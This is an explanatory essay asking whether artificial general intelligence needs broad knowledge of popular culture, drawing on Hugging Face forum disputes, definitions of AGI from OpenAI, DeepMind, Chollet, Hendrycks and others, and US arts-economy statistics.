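# Whether artificial general intelligence needs broad knowledge of entertainment and popular culture

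## The argument and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of human mental ability. Definitions differ over what that range includes, such as whether it covers knowledge of popular culture, meaning the films, television, music, games, sport, celebrities, memes and popular books that many people know. Some hold that a system cannot count as generally intelligent without this knowledge, because entertainment is a large part of the economy and work in it depends on cultural context. Others answer that a system that reasons well, learns quickly and can look facts up does not need to remember facts like the cast of a sitcom.

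Much of the argument has taken place in complaints about particular products. Hugging Face is a website where companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each model has a discussion page. Between 2024 and 2026, a pseudonymous user, phil111, complained on one page after another that the new models could answer questions about mathematics and code but no longer about popular shows and songs.

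### The dispute on Hugging Face

In September 2024, phil111's *There's a HUGE drop in popular knowledge from v2 to v2.5* criticized Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Asked who sang "Dear Future Husband", the largest Qwen2.5 model named Mandy Moore, while a Google model about a thirty-sixth of its size correctly named Meghan Trainor. Size therefore could not explain the error, and phil111 blamed the training data, saying that Alibaba had sacrificed popular knowledge to gain a few points on academic tests such as the MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model that has learned a fact only weakly can fail to recall it unaided but still pick it out of four options, which would explain how Qwen2.5 scored higher while recalling less.

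Two complaints about use accompanied this argument, and phil111 repeated them for the next two years. The first is that people want to chat about what they care about, and a model cannot do that if it knows nothing about the subject. The second is that a model cannot write a decent story about something if it has the basic facts wrong.

Popular culture doesn't particularly interest phil111, who explained in *This Mistral Small has FAR less knowledge than the last*, an early 2025 thread about a model from the French company Mistral, that they never watch sport and had seen one film in ten years. They quiz models on popular culture because the MMLU leaves it out, so a gap there suggests that a company has trained narrowly for the test. phil111 also argues that the answers themselves are worth knowing, but a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

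The best reply in the Qwen thread came from a user called CED6688, who had connected two Qwen2.5 models to a simple web-search program and asked them about the new *Shogun* series, including its Emmy awards and what the winners said. CED6688 reported that the models answered everything correctly, with up-to-date information. CED6688 also suspected that more stored trivia would do harm, because a model with partial knowledge of an answer is less likely to search for it. Another user, Handgun1773, proposed using Meta's Llama for pop culture questions and Qwen for technical ones.

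Others argued that a small model has a fixed number of parameters, so any used for sitcoms are unavailable for something else. In *This Model Has Virtually No Broad Knowledge*, a 2026 thread phil111 opened about a small model from the company Liquid, one user wanted such a model to "code, reason, and search" and to leave the facts and figures to a web tool. phil111 responds to the argument about limited parameters that older models of similar size had both broad knowledge and other abilities, so the loss must come from how companies train. That is a good reply to the claim that the loss was unavoidable, but it doesn't address the view that a small model should give up some of this knowledge to be better at other tasks.

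The disagreement may be partly about how models are labelled, not only about intelligence. In *Thanks. Dedicated math and coding models is the only reasonable path forward*, phil111 welcomed specialist models and asked only that general-purpose ones stay general. In the 2025 thread *This model is unbelievably ignorant*, another user, ayylmaonade, agreed with phil111 about OpenAI's gpt-oss, but later disagreed about the Liquid model, which its makers had described as a tool-using specialist. What a model's maker had promised seems to have mattered a good deal, at least to ayylmaonade.

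The exchange closest to a claim about intelligence itself is in *What on earth did you guys do*, a 2026 thread that amarosnithe opened about ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model. In it, phil111 argued that a model without even superficial popular knowledge "isn't an AI model" and is at most a tool. amarosnithe replied that nobody thinks less of a calculator for not knowing who Barack Obama was, and that the model's description advertised mathematics and coding. But the calculator example also supports phil111's argument, because a calculator is excellent at what it does and still nobody calls it generally intelligent.

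### Stored knowledge, retrieval and two kinds of intelligence

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it predicts each next piece of text in a very large collection. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the right continuations slightly more likely. If Trainor's name appears beside that song title often enough in the training text, the model will complete the sentence correctly, and in that sense it has stored the fact. The model has no separate entry for the song. The parameters that store the fact also serve other purposes, so the model tends to retain rare facts less well than common ones, and later training can make them less reliable.

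phil111's tests show the pattern from outside. In most models, errors rise gradually as the shows get more obscure. Qwen2.5 gave the full cast of *Friends* without a mistake and then fell off sharply. Hallucination is the usual word for what comes after the drop: a false statement that the model presents as fact.

Whether a model has stored a fact is also a matter of degree. A Mistral employee who looked into phil111's complaint found that the new model gave a wrong name when asked which actresses played the two ex-wives in *Two and a Half Men*. It named both correctly after the employee told it to act as a film and television expert and turned off random variation in its word choice. The previous version had answered correctly without these changes. The employee concluded that the knowledge was in some sense still there, but granted that nobody can rewrite the instructions for each question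 until the answer is right.

One reason developers let this knowledge slip may be that it is hard to check. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, notes that more specialised stages now follow general pretraining, and that developers were applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training on problems whose answers a program can check) mainly to mathematics and code. A commenter in the Qwen thread made the related point that developers can test code by running it but have no such test for invented practice data about the wider world. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, similarly said that wit is hard to benchmark, in reply to phil111's 2025 thread *Where's the knowledge?*

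Retrieval lets a model use facts it hasn't stored. A program fetches text from a search engine or database and gives it to the model while the model works, so the fact only has to be in the fetched text. *Knoll* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) presents a system in which users write small modules of local knowledge and the software adds the relevant ones to each question. The system is meant for knowledge that a model is unlikely to have learned from the internet, such as an organisation's policies, a person's preferences or the latest news. This week's hits fit that description because they are news, but old hits are common in the training data.

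The disagreement fits a distinction from psychology fairly well. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) recounts Raymond Cattell's 1963 proposal that general intelligence has two main components. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills acquired over a lifetime, and fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on specific prior knowledge. phil111 argued for the crystallized component when he or she once asked whether people would rather talk to a normal person or to a hermit with a slightly higher IQ who knows a tenth as much about humanity. amarosnithe's side cares mostly about the fluid component. Cattell's scheme includes both, but it doesn't settle how much of a person's crystallized intelligence must be knowledge of popular culture such as television.

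### The economic argument in four steps

It is hard to find a published statement of the full claim that AGI must know films and songs because the entertainment economy is large. The material above does not amount to that claim, since phil111's demand concerns general-purpose chat models. The version below is therefore a reconstruction that combines phil111's arguments about stories, humour and retrieval with definitions of AGI in terms of work.

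1. An AGI must be able to do most, or all, economically valuable work.
2. Entertainment and related sectors are a large part of that work.
3. The work in those sectors needs cultural context.
4. A model must have that context stored in its parameters, because looking it up is not good enough.

If all four hold, an AGI must have broad stored knowledge of popular culture. Each of them invites an objection.

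The premise about work comes from OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and argues that it isn't general, because valuable work is only a subset of what minds do. The paper favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, and a system could do well on that measure even if it started out knowing no songs. Other definitions are stricter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a five-level scale from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose top level covers every human cognitive task in every domain.

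Whether the standard is "most" or "all" valuable work affects how much the size of the entertainment sector matters. Let *c* be the share of valuable work that needs knowledge of popular culture. A system with no such knowledge can still do the remaining 1 − *c*. If "most" means more than half, the system fails only if *c* is at least one half, which would require an enormous entertainment sector. If the standard is "all", the system fails if *c* is above zero, even if only one joke-writing job needs this knowledge. The premise about the sector's size therefore matters only if the standard is somewhere in between, such as nine tenths. People who make the economic argument need to say which standard they mean.

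*AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) is the closest published work to the argument from the size of the sector. It considers the possibility that AI's main impact will come from its capacity to amuse people, tell stories and help pass the time, which is a claim about what people will use AI for. phil111 similarly points to the millions or billions of people who care about popular culture, and suggests that the big commercial models hold so much of it because their owners want a broad audience. The objection is that revenue and audience figures overstate the amount of work that requires cultural knowledge. Someone chatting with a model about a film is not doing a job, and a film studio employs many electricians and accountants whose tasks would be much the same in a cement company.

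phil111's evidence that models need context comes from using them. Their stories about popular things turn to nonsense because the details are wrong, and they miss common references, jokes and metaphors. The natural objection is that quiz knowledge is different from craft. phil111's published questions are about casts, albums and years. A comedy writer has to know what an audience will recognise and what it is tired of, and a system could conceivably know that while muddling the actors' surnames. Much fiction also has invented characters. phil111 also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which learned heavily from textbook-like material and wrote absurd and contradictory stories when asked for original ones. But phil111 blames several things for this, including censorship and repetitive synthetic data, and the models were small, so the example can't show that missing knowledge was the cause.

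The remaining question is whether a model must store this knowledge or can look it up. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, phil111 objected to a developer that had let its model search during SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions meant to measure recall. phil111 argued that nearly all models score about the same when they can consult a database, but those without the knowledge in their parameters still write incoherent stories. Elsewhere phil111 says that retrieval is slow, needs a connection, and uses up memory on the fetched text, and that the model breaks a story's flow by forcing loose facts into it.

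The complaints about speed, connections and memory concern running models on home computers, and they seem irrelevant to what counts as AGI. The complaint about flow is more serious, as is phil111's related argument in the gpt-oss thread that humour and metaphor connect pieces of knowledge that seem unrelated. If a model fails to notice an allusion, nothing prompts it to search for the reference.

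The objection is that good search may be enough, and that stored facts go out of date. One participant in the ZAYA1 thread asked what would happen if Charlie Sheen changed his legal name. phil111's preferred remedy also weakens the premise that the facts must be stored in the model. In the 2025 thread *An Improvement, But Q3 30b Still Has Very Little General Knowledge*, phil111 proposed a compact database of bare facts (singer linked to album linked to songs), kept on the computer's disk and left unchanged while the model trained around it. When another user asked whether this was just retrieval, phil111 conceded that it was similar. If such a database worked, the facts would sit outside the parameters, and whether they counted as "stored in the model" would depend on how tightly the database and the model were joined.

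### The transfer argument

People often combine the economic argument with a separate one, the transfer argument, which holds that learning about culture improves a system's other abilities, such as coding or planning. The usual reasoning is that text about ordinary life teaches a model how people and institutions behave, and that even technical requests assume much of this knowledge. The transfer argument doesn't depend on any of the four steps. If it is right, developers should train on popular culture even if the entertainment industry employs nobody. But it doesn't show that a system needs to retain knowledge of popular culture, since a model might gain from reading a million film reviews and then forget who was in the films.

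phil111 mostly does not make this argument. The recurring charge in the threads is that training on code damages cultural knowledge, which is a claim about interference. And someone who believed that culture made models much better at code would hardly recommend splitting coding off into dedicated models. The nearest phil111 comes is the remark that a metaphor takes two unrelated things, so one model has to contain both. Handgun1773 held something like the opposite of transfer: high-quality "logical" data seems to do more for a model's intelligence than ordinary human knowledge does, even when that knowledge is accurate.

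### How much knowledge the claim requires

As phil111 describes it, the demand covers only what millions of people know. Critics sometimes answer as though it covered all human knowledge, which no person has. When one user in the gpt-oss thread pointed out that the model didn't know the names of all the professors at Stanford either, phil111 called this a red herring. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also limits general knowledge to what is familiar to most well-educated people, or important enough that most of them have come across it.

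Even so, phil111's standard goes beyond what any one well-informed adult knows, because it combines what is popular in every country and age group. One regular test question is about *Corner Gas*, a sitcom that was very popular in Canada. In the Qwen thread, another user's standard question was about Viktor Tsoi, a Soviet rock singer whom phil111 described as arguably the most famous Russian singer. Many Canadians could answer the first question and many Russians the second, but few people could answer both.

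Whether an AGI needs everything people collectively know about popular culture depends on what it has to match. If it has to match a single educated adult, one person's share of that knowledge is enough, and that share might include very little about television. If it has to do most of the work in an economy, it replaces Canadian scriptwriters and Russian music journalists alike, so it needs, by one means or another, what each of them knows.

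## What definitions of AGI say about cultural knowledge

Only one of the main definitions of AGI mentions popular culture by name, and it gives the subject one point out of a hundred. The others concern work, tasks or the ability to learn. One way to compare them is to imagine a "culture-blind system" that knows nothing about popular culture but is at least as good as people at everything that doesn't depend on it. This system would be an AGI under some definitions but not others, and several are worded too loosely to tell.

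The oldest definition of AGI comes from a 1997 article about military technology by Mark Gubrud. As quoted by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, it describes systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition doesn't specify what kind of knowledge counts as general. Because the article was about military technology, the phrase presumably meant the knowledge that industrial and military work requires, and a system that knew nothing about popular culture would meet the definition.

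### Most work, nearly all tasks, all tasks

OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" comes from its 2018 charter. Even if "most" means more than half, the charter gives no method for measuring the total. It could be measured in jobs, hours or dollars, and entertainment, where a few stars earn a great deal, would have a different share under each measure.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2026 comparison of definitions, Todd takes OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. This is much stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's wording. A system that was very bad at scriptwriting, music journalism and sports commentary might not meet it.

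In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make a different criticism of the charter, that some tasks people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They grant that economic measures may capture creativity indirectly, through the books and films it produces. This gives the economic argument some support, because making a film then counts as valuable work, but knowing how to make a film is different from quiz knowledge.

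Task-based definitions vary in the same way. Todd quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whose standard is matching people on "nearly all of the cognitive things" they do. METR's wording is "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, under which an AI must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, and the website Keep the Future Human describes full AGI as doing all the cognitive things that even the most capable people do. The culture-blind system fails both of these stricter definitions, because explaining why a parody is funny is a cognitive thing that people do.

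If a definition requires an AGI to do "most" or "nearly all" tasks, whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how the tasks are divided up. If "follow a conversation about entertainment" is one of two hundred tasks, a system that knows nothing about popular culture fails half a percent of the list. If the list instead has separate entries for sitcoms, soap operas, pop lyrics, match reports, game dialogue and celebrity interviews, the same system fails several times as much. Until someone publishes the list, "most tasks" doesn't settle whether an AGI needs to know about popular culture.

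Even a definition that requires AGI to perform "all" human tasks doesn't strictly require stored cultural knowledge. A system could meet it by looking up every reference quickly and well enough, except on tasks that test memory, such as a pub quiz that bans phones.

### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

In a Google DeepMind paper, Morris and colleagues proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. Their Levels of AGI rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for general systems. "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" best matches many existing definitions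 of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Virtuoso", which they now call "Exceptional".

The framework requires a system to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks, not all, so a system without knowledge of popular culture could still be a Competent AGI, or even a Superhuman one. The framework also rates what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that looks facts up can still qualify. It also requires the ability to learn new skills, and a system with that ability could presumably study popular culture when a job required it.

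However, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard on any particular task is higher than it may look. A system's written English has to match that of people who are literate and fluent, and its jokes would presumably be compared with those of people who can write jokes. Morris and colleagues also want the test tasks to be ones that people value, whether economically, socially or artistically. Tasks chosen this way would probably include some entertainment.

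*Levels of AGI* doesn't list the tasks a system should be tested on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that frameworks of this kind offer no single threshold, and that the choice of benchmarks for Levels of AGI remains tied to the laboratory that wrote it. *Defining AI Agents* reports another criticism, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. A capable system that knows little about popular culture fits neither category well. It isn't narrow, but calling it general without qualification hides a gap that a scriptwriter would quickly notice. The five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose could place it high, but below the top level.

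*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The results would form a profile showing where the system falls among those adults on each faculty. The framework doesn't set an official pass mark, but according to the paper, a system that lags behind humans in any of the ten faculties would fall short of the generality of human intelligence.

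In this scheme, memory includes world knowledge, which in turn includes domain knowledge. "Social-cultural knowledge" is the last of eight examples of domain knowledge, after law, finance, medicine and others. Burnell and colleagues don't explain whether the phrase covers sitcoms or only things like customs and institutions.

Whether the gap would matter depends on how they combine the scores, which they don't specify. If the knowledge score were a simple average over those eight domains, the culture-blind system would score 87.5% with perfect marks in seven of them and zero in culture. That would be far above the human median, because an ordinary adult knows some popular culture but little law, medicine or coding. A separate score for each domain would show the gap.

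Burnell and colleagues are also torn about whether to allow search. They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But they recognize that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical facts, the test no longer measures its memory. At minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools. If both the people and the system can search, a quiz about film casts would mostly test searching, and the culture-blind system should do well.

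### Definitions based on learning

In 2007 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one sentence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes it: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version, called universal intelligence, adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

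Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments have most of the weight.

A world that rewards knowing who sang "Dear Future Husband" has to contain the singer, the song and an audience, so the program for it is presumably very long. If it is a thousand bits longer than the program for some simple game, the world's weight in the measure is 2^1000 times smaller. A system with no knowledge of popular culture would therefore lose almost nothing from its score. But the same is true of a system with no knowledge of France, so this result shows little about popular culture in particular. The measure also has no threshold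 for AGI, and nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

Chollet's own definition addresses knowledge more directly. He calls intelligence a measure of a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what the system started with, how much practice it had and how hard it was to generalize from that practice.

The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. A task produces situations and scores the responses to them. During training, the learner sees situations and feedback, and builds what Chollet calls a skill program, a frozen version of its ability at that one task. The skill program then faces new situations without the learner's help, and its average score is its skill. Intelligence is a property of the learner, and depends on how little it needed in order to produce that skill. Leaving out some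 weighting terms, each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where priors are knowledge the learner had before training on the task. Knowledge therefore goes in the denominator. Suppose two systems become equally good at recognizing film parodies, one after watching ten thousand films and the other after watching twenty. On Chollet's definition the second is much more intelligent, even though the first would win any film quiz.

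Without the denominator, developers could increase a system's skill as much as they like with more training data. Chollet infers that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, therefore excludes anything people have to learn. Its puzzles use coloured grids and assume only the basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes that humans seem to be born with. Chollet argues that such a test shouldn't even rely on language, arrows or the concept of a cat, which also rules out knowledge of celebrities.

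The culture-blind system passes, provided that it could learn about popular culture efficiently when exposed to it. A system that couldn't learn from films might not pass. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues review, has the same consequence, because it requires a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

By Chollet's standard, phil111's quizzes fail as a test of intelligence. But phil111 uses them mainly to find out what a company trained its model on, and they suit that purpose because they measure acquired knowledge. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the goal is only for a system to do a given task. For example, a model's ability to learn about *Friends* efficiently is of little use to someone who wants to chat about the show tonight. Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a guide for research,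 without claiming it is the only correct one, and one can accept it while wanting more from anything called an AGI.

### Tests that a judge sets

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The judge may ask about anything, including last night's television. A system that knew nothing about popular culture would struggle to pass. It could claim not to follow music, as plenty of people don't, but almost everyone has heard of at least a few singers, films, athletes or celebrities.

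Knowing too much is also a risk. A contestant who could discuss both *Corner Gas* and Viktor Tsoi in detail would seem suspicious, so a machine does best if it knows about as much popular culture as one person, or hides anything beyond that. The Turing test comes closer than any other well-known test to requiring cultural knowledge, but it does so because the machine has to impersonate a human, which is a common complaint about the test. Andrew Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Morris and colleagues add that modern language models already pass some versions of the test, and conclude that passing is not enough for AGI.

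Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, proposes replacing the Turing test with a Turing-AGI Test based on work. A judge designs a remote job lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The test-taker, either an AI or a skilled human professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. In Ng's example, the test-taker trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, getting feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the professional.

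The culture-blind system would pass as a call-centre operator. If the judge chose a week in the writers' room of a late-night comedy show, the system would have the internet and some time to prepare, but it would be competing with someone who had absorbed the material over decades. Since the judge may choose any such job, a system could be sure of passing only if it were ready for the comedy show. However, the test does not require stored knowledge, because both contestants may look things up. Ng also considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can", which is an "all" definition.

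Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has suggested five tasks for judging whether a system is an AGI, and two of them are understanding a film and understanding a novel. (The others are cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a long program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into symbols.) A judge could show the system a film made that morning, so it could pass without already knowing the film. It would need to understand people and stories, and have enough background to catch any allusions.

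### One point out of a hundred

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 31 others. It covers cultural knowledge in more detail than any other definition, and requires an AGI to have at least the range and level of mental ability of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed from Cattell's division between fluid and crystallized intelligence and underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of a total AGI score.

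General knowledge, one of the ten, has five parts worth 2% each: commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. Culture consists of current affairs and popular culture, worth 1% each. The paper describes popular culture as knowledge of widely recognized art, music, literature, media and public figures.

The sample questions on current affairs include who the US president is and whether Microsoft's market value is over five trillion dollars. Popular culture has three sample items. The first is a photograph with the question "Who is this?" In the second, the tester plays the start of "White Christmas", stops after "I'm dreaming of a white", and asks for the next word. In the third, the tester plays "Magmoor Caverns", a piece of video-game music, and asks whether most people in the country would have heard it. The correct answer is no. This item tests a sense of what is famous, which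 is closer to what a comedy writer needs than knowledge of casts and release dates.

The paper acknowledges that its cultural examples are centred on the United States. A well-educated professor in Jakarta could still not know how "White Christmas" continues. The paper also sets no pass mark for popular culture, so graders have to decide for themselves how much knowledge is enough. For physics, by contrast, a top score on certain advanced exams for American high-school students is enough, and for commonsense the paper sets minimum scores on two published benchmarks.

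In the paper, GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 0 of a possible 2 percentage points for culture and 27% overall. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 1 point for culture and 57% overall. GPT-4's zero is poor evidence that it knew no popular culture, because all three sample items require a model to see or hear, and according to the paper GPT-4 could do neither. The paper doesn't specify which half of the culture score GPT-5 earned.

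Both models are well out of date, and no one seems to have published a complete scoring of a later one. The *A Definition of AGI* website still shows only these two. In early 2026 Todd guessed, without scoring the model, that GPT-5.4 would not reach 100% on every ability, even with software to help it work as an agent.

If the culture-blind system took this test and got everything else right, it would lose the one point for popular culture and score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% signifies AGI and treat any shortfall as progress still to be made, so by their rule the system isn't an AGI. This is the only definition here that specifies how many points a system loses for knowing no popular culture.

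The rule provides limited support for requiring knowledge of popular culture, because it applies to every other point as well. A system also drops to 99% if it can't list enough palindromes in a minute, or sketch enough different designs by joining up dots. Many well-educated adults would lose a point somewhere, and the paper acknowledges that 100% represents a highly proficient individual who has mastered all the tested areas. It also describes its weights as one of many possible choices. A system that scores 99% and doesn't know "White Christmas" would hardly be impaired. The paper recommends publishing a system's whole profile because a total can mislead, and gives the example of a system that scores 90% but would be severely impaired because it can't form long-term memories.

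Films and games also appear elsewhere in the test, but mostly as material for testing other abilities. To check memory for long videos, a tester shows the system a whole film, such as *Wicked* or *Avengers: Infinity War*, and asks what happened. The system doesn't need to know the film beforehand. One question, about *Star Wars*, asks for Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count according to Ben Kenobi, and the correct answer is that the film doesn't discuss it. Midi-chlorians come from a later film in the series, so a system with no knowledge of *Star Wars* might answer this question more easily than a fan would.

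The section on hallucination, worth 4%, comes closer to requiring stored knowledge. It covers people, places and television shows, and testers must turn off search. But its aim is to catch false statements, so the culture-blind system could earn these points by stating when it lacks information.

Hendrycks and colleagues include popular culture because educated adults know some, and they reject the economic reason for including it. They write that they measure cognitive abilities and not "specialized economically valuable know-how", and they leave economic measurement to others. They note that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of how much entertainment matters to the economy. The paper can be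 cited for the conclusion that an AGI should know some popular culture, but not for the premises of the economic argument.

### Whether search is a workaround

Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept looking up every song as a substitute for knowing songs. They use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength in one area to compensate for a serious weakness in another, which they say creates a "brittle illusion of general capability". Their two main examples are search and giving a model an enormous amount of text to read at once because it can't form lasting memories. In their view, search hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it lacks a memory that grows with experience, such as a person's memory of what a colleague said last month.

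One objection is that the line between a workaround and a real ability is arbitrary. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses their skill with text to make up for weaker logic. This fits the description of a contortion, but Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that could do this and gave it credit for the results. They criticize very long inputs partly for being inefficient and expensive, but expense can't separate workarounds from real abilities, because training any language model is very expensive. A harder objection to answer is that switching off search assumes that a mind has to be a single unit. If a future system consisted of a model and a database that always worked together, removing the database before the test would be a bit like removing part of someone's brain before testing their memory.

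Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable defence when the aim is diagnosis. Psychologists take away people's phones during memory tests to measure memory alone, and a developer who wants to know which part of a system is weak has to do something similar. They are also right that no search engine holds what a user told the model last month, but that has little to do with old films and songs, which are all over the internet. The reply seems stronger when the aim is to decide what counts as an AGI. If two systems can do all the same things equally well and equally fast, it is hard to see why one should be disqualified because of where it stores its facts. Whether a system with search can do all the same things is an empirical question.

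The paper sets rules on search for only some subjects. Testers turn it off for commonsense questions and leave it on for current affairs, presumably because no model can have learned the latest news in training. The paper has no search rule for popular culture, science or history. Its instructions for popular culture specify only that the test uses text, sound and images.

This omission matters because the culture-blind system's result depends on whether it can use search. Without search, it scores 99% and doesn't count as an AGI. With search, it could write down the words of "White Christmas" as it heard them, look up the next word and answer correctly. It could also look for matches to the photograph and check how well known the game music is. It might then score 100% and count as an AGI without having stored any facts about popular culture.

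### The definitions compared

In the table, "knowing" popular culture includes looking it up, unless the entry mentions stored knowledge.

| Definition or test | What it asks for | Must the system know popular culture? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Depends on "most": no if the work that needs it is under half, possibly yes if "most" means almost any job |
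| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Depends on "most" and on a task list that doesn't exist yet; probably no |
| Hinton's definition, and METR's | Human level on nearly all, or the vast majority of, cognitive tasks | Depends on how one counts tasks |
| Keep the Future Human | All the cognitive things that the most capable people do | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | A profile to compare with a sample of adults | No, if other knowledge can make up for it in the memory score |
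| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Achieving goals across all computable environments | No |
| Chollet's definition | Learning new skills efficiently | No, but it must be able to learn about it |
| Turing test | Passing for a human in conversation | Yes in practice, about as much as one person knows |
| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | Doing a job of the judge's choice as well as a professional | Depends on the job |
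| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% on tests of ten abilities | Yes, for one point; unclear whether the knowledge must be stored |

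## How much work and use depends on popular culture

Under definitions of AGI that refer to work, the answer depends heavily on *c*, the share of valuable work that needs knowledge of popular culture. Nobody seems to have measured *c* directly, but US government figures on the size of the arts sector and on pay in about 830 occupations allow a rough estimate. The estimate ranges from about 0.5% to 9% of wages, depending mostly on whether teaching is counted as work that needs this knowledge.

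### The size of the arts economy

Arts and cultural production contributed $1.17 trillion to the US economy in 2023, or 4.2% of gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what the country produces), and accounted for 5.4 million jobs, according to *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025). People usually cite this figure, which comes from the agency that calculates US GDP. The sector contributed more than transportation and warehousing, and over four times as much as farming, forestry and fishing, according to *The U.S. Arts Economy in 2023* (National Endowment for the Arts, 2025).

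The account stops at 2023. *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026) reports that the bureau announced in February 2026 that it was ending the series. *Why Partnerships and Data Matter to the Future of the Arts* (2026), from NASAA, the association of state arts agencies, explains that the account had little legal protection because two agencies had set it up between themselves and no law required it.

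The 4.2% is far less than half the economy, and much of it doesn't depend on popular culture. The account includes architects, museums, jewellery makers, art classes in public schools and the builders of arts venues. Washington has the largest share of any state, at 9.8%, ahead of California and New York. Publishing and retail contribute most there, and the account counts some software as publishing. The bureau also separates "core" arts industries, worth $266 billion, from "supporting" ones, worth $874 billion, but this doesn't isolate popular culture. The core consists of performing arts, museums, design and education, and film and television are in the supporting group.

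Adding up the relevant industries gives a closer approximation to popular culture. In 2023 web publishing and streaming contributed $182 billion, broadcasting $149 billion, publishing $125 billion, film and video $91 billion, and independent artists, writers and performers $44 billion. *ACPSA Industry Key 2023*, a table of the account's industries, lists another $28 billion for venues and festivals that present live performances and $18 billion for theatre companies, orchestras and similar groups. The total is about $636 billion, or 2.3% of GDP. This figure is rough because it leaves out sound recording but includes newspapers and opera.

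These figures measure value added, which is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Total revenue is larger because it counts the same money more than once. Suppose a cinema sells a ticket for $12 and passes $6 to a distributor, which passes $4 to the studio. Together the three companies report $22 in revenue but add only $12 of value. Headlines about the entertainment industry often use revenue, which can make the industry look much larger than its share of GDP.

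Arts workers earned $554 billion in pay and benefits in 2023, about 47% of the sector's value added. Most of the rest went to the owners of companies, equipment and copyrights. A copyright owner can collect royalties on an old hit for decades with hardly anyone working on it.

An industry's value added can grow while its employment falls. The National Endowment for the Arts found that the value added by film and by sound recording has grown strongly since 2019, but over the same period employment fell by 13.0% in film and 9.5% in sound recording. Since OpenAI's definition refers to work, wages seem the better measure, although someone who stresses the word "valuable" could argue for value added.

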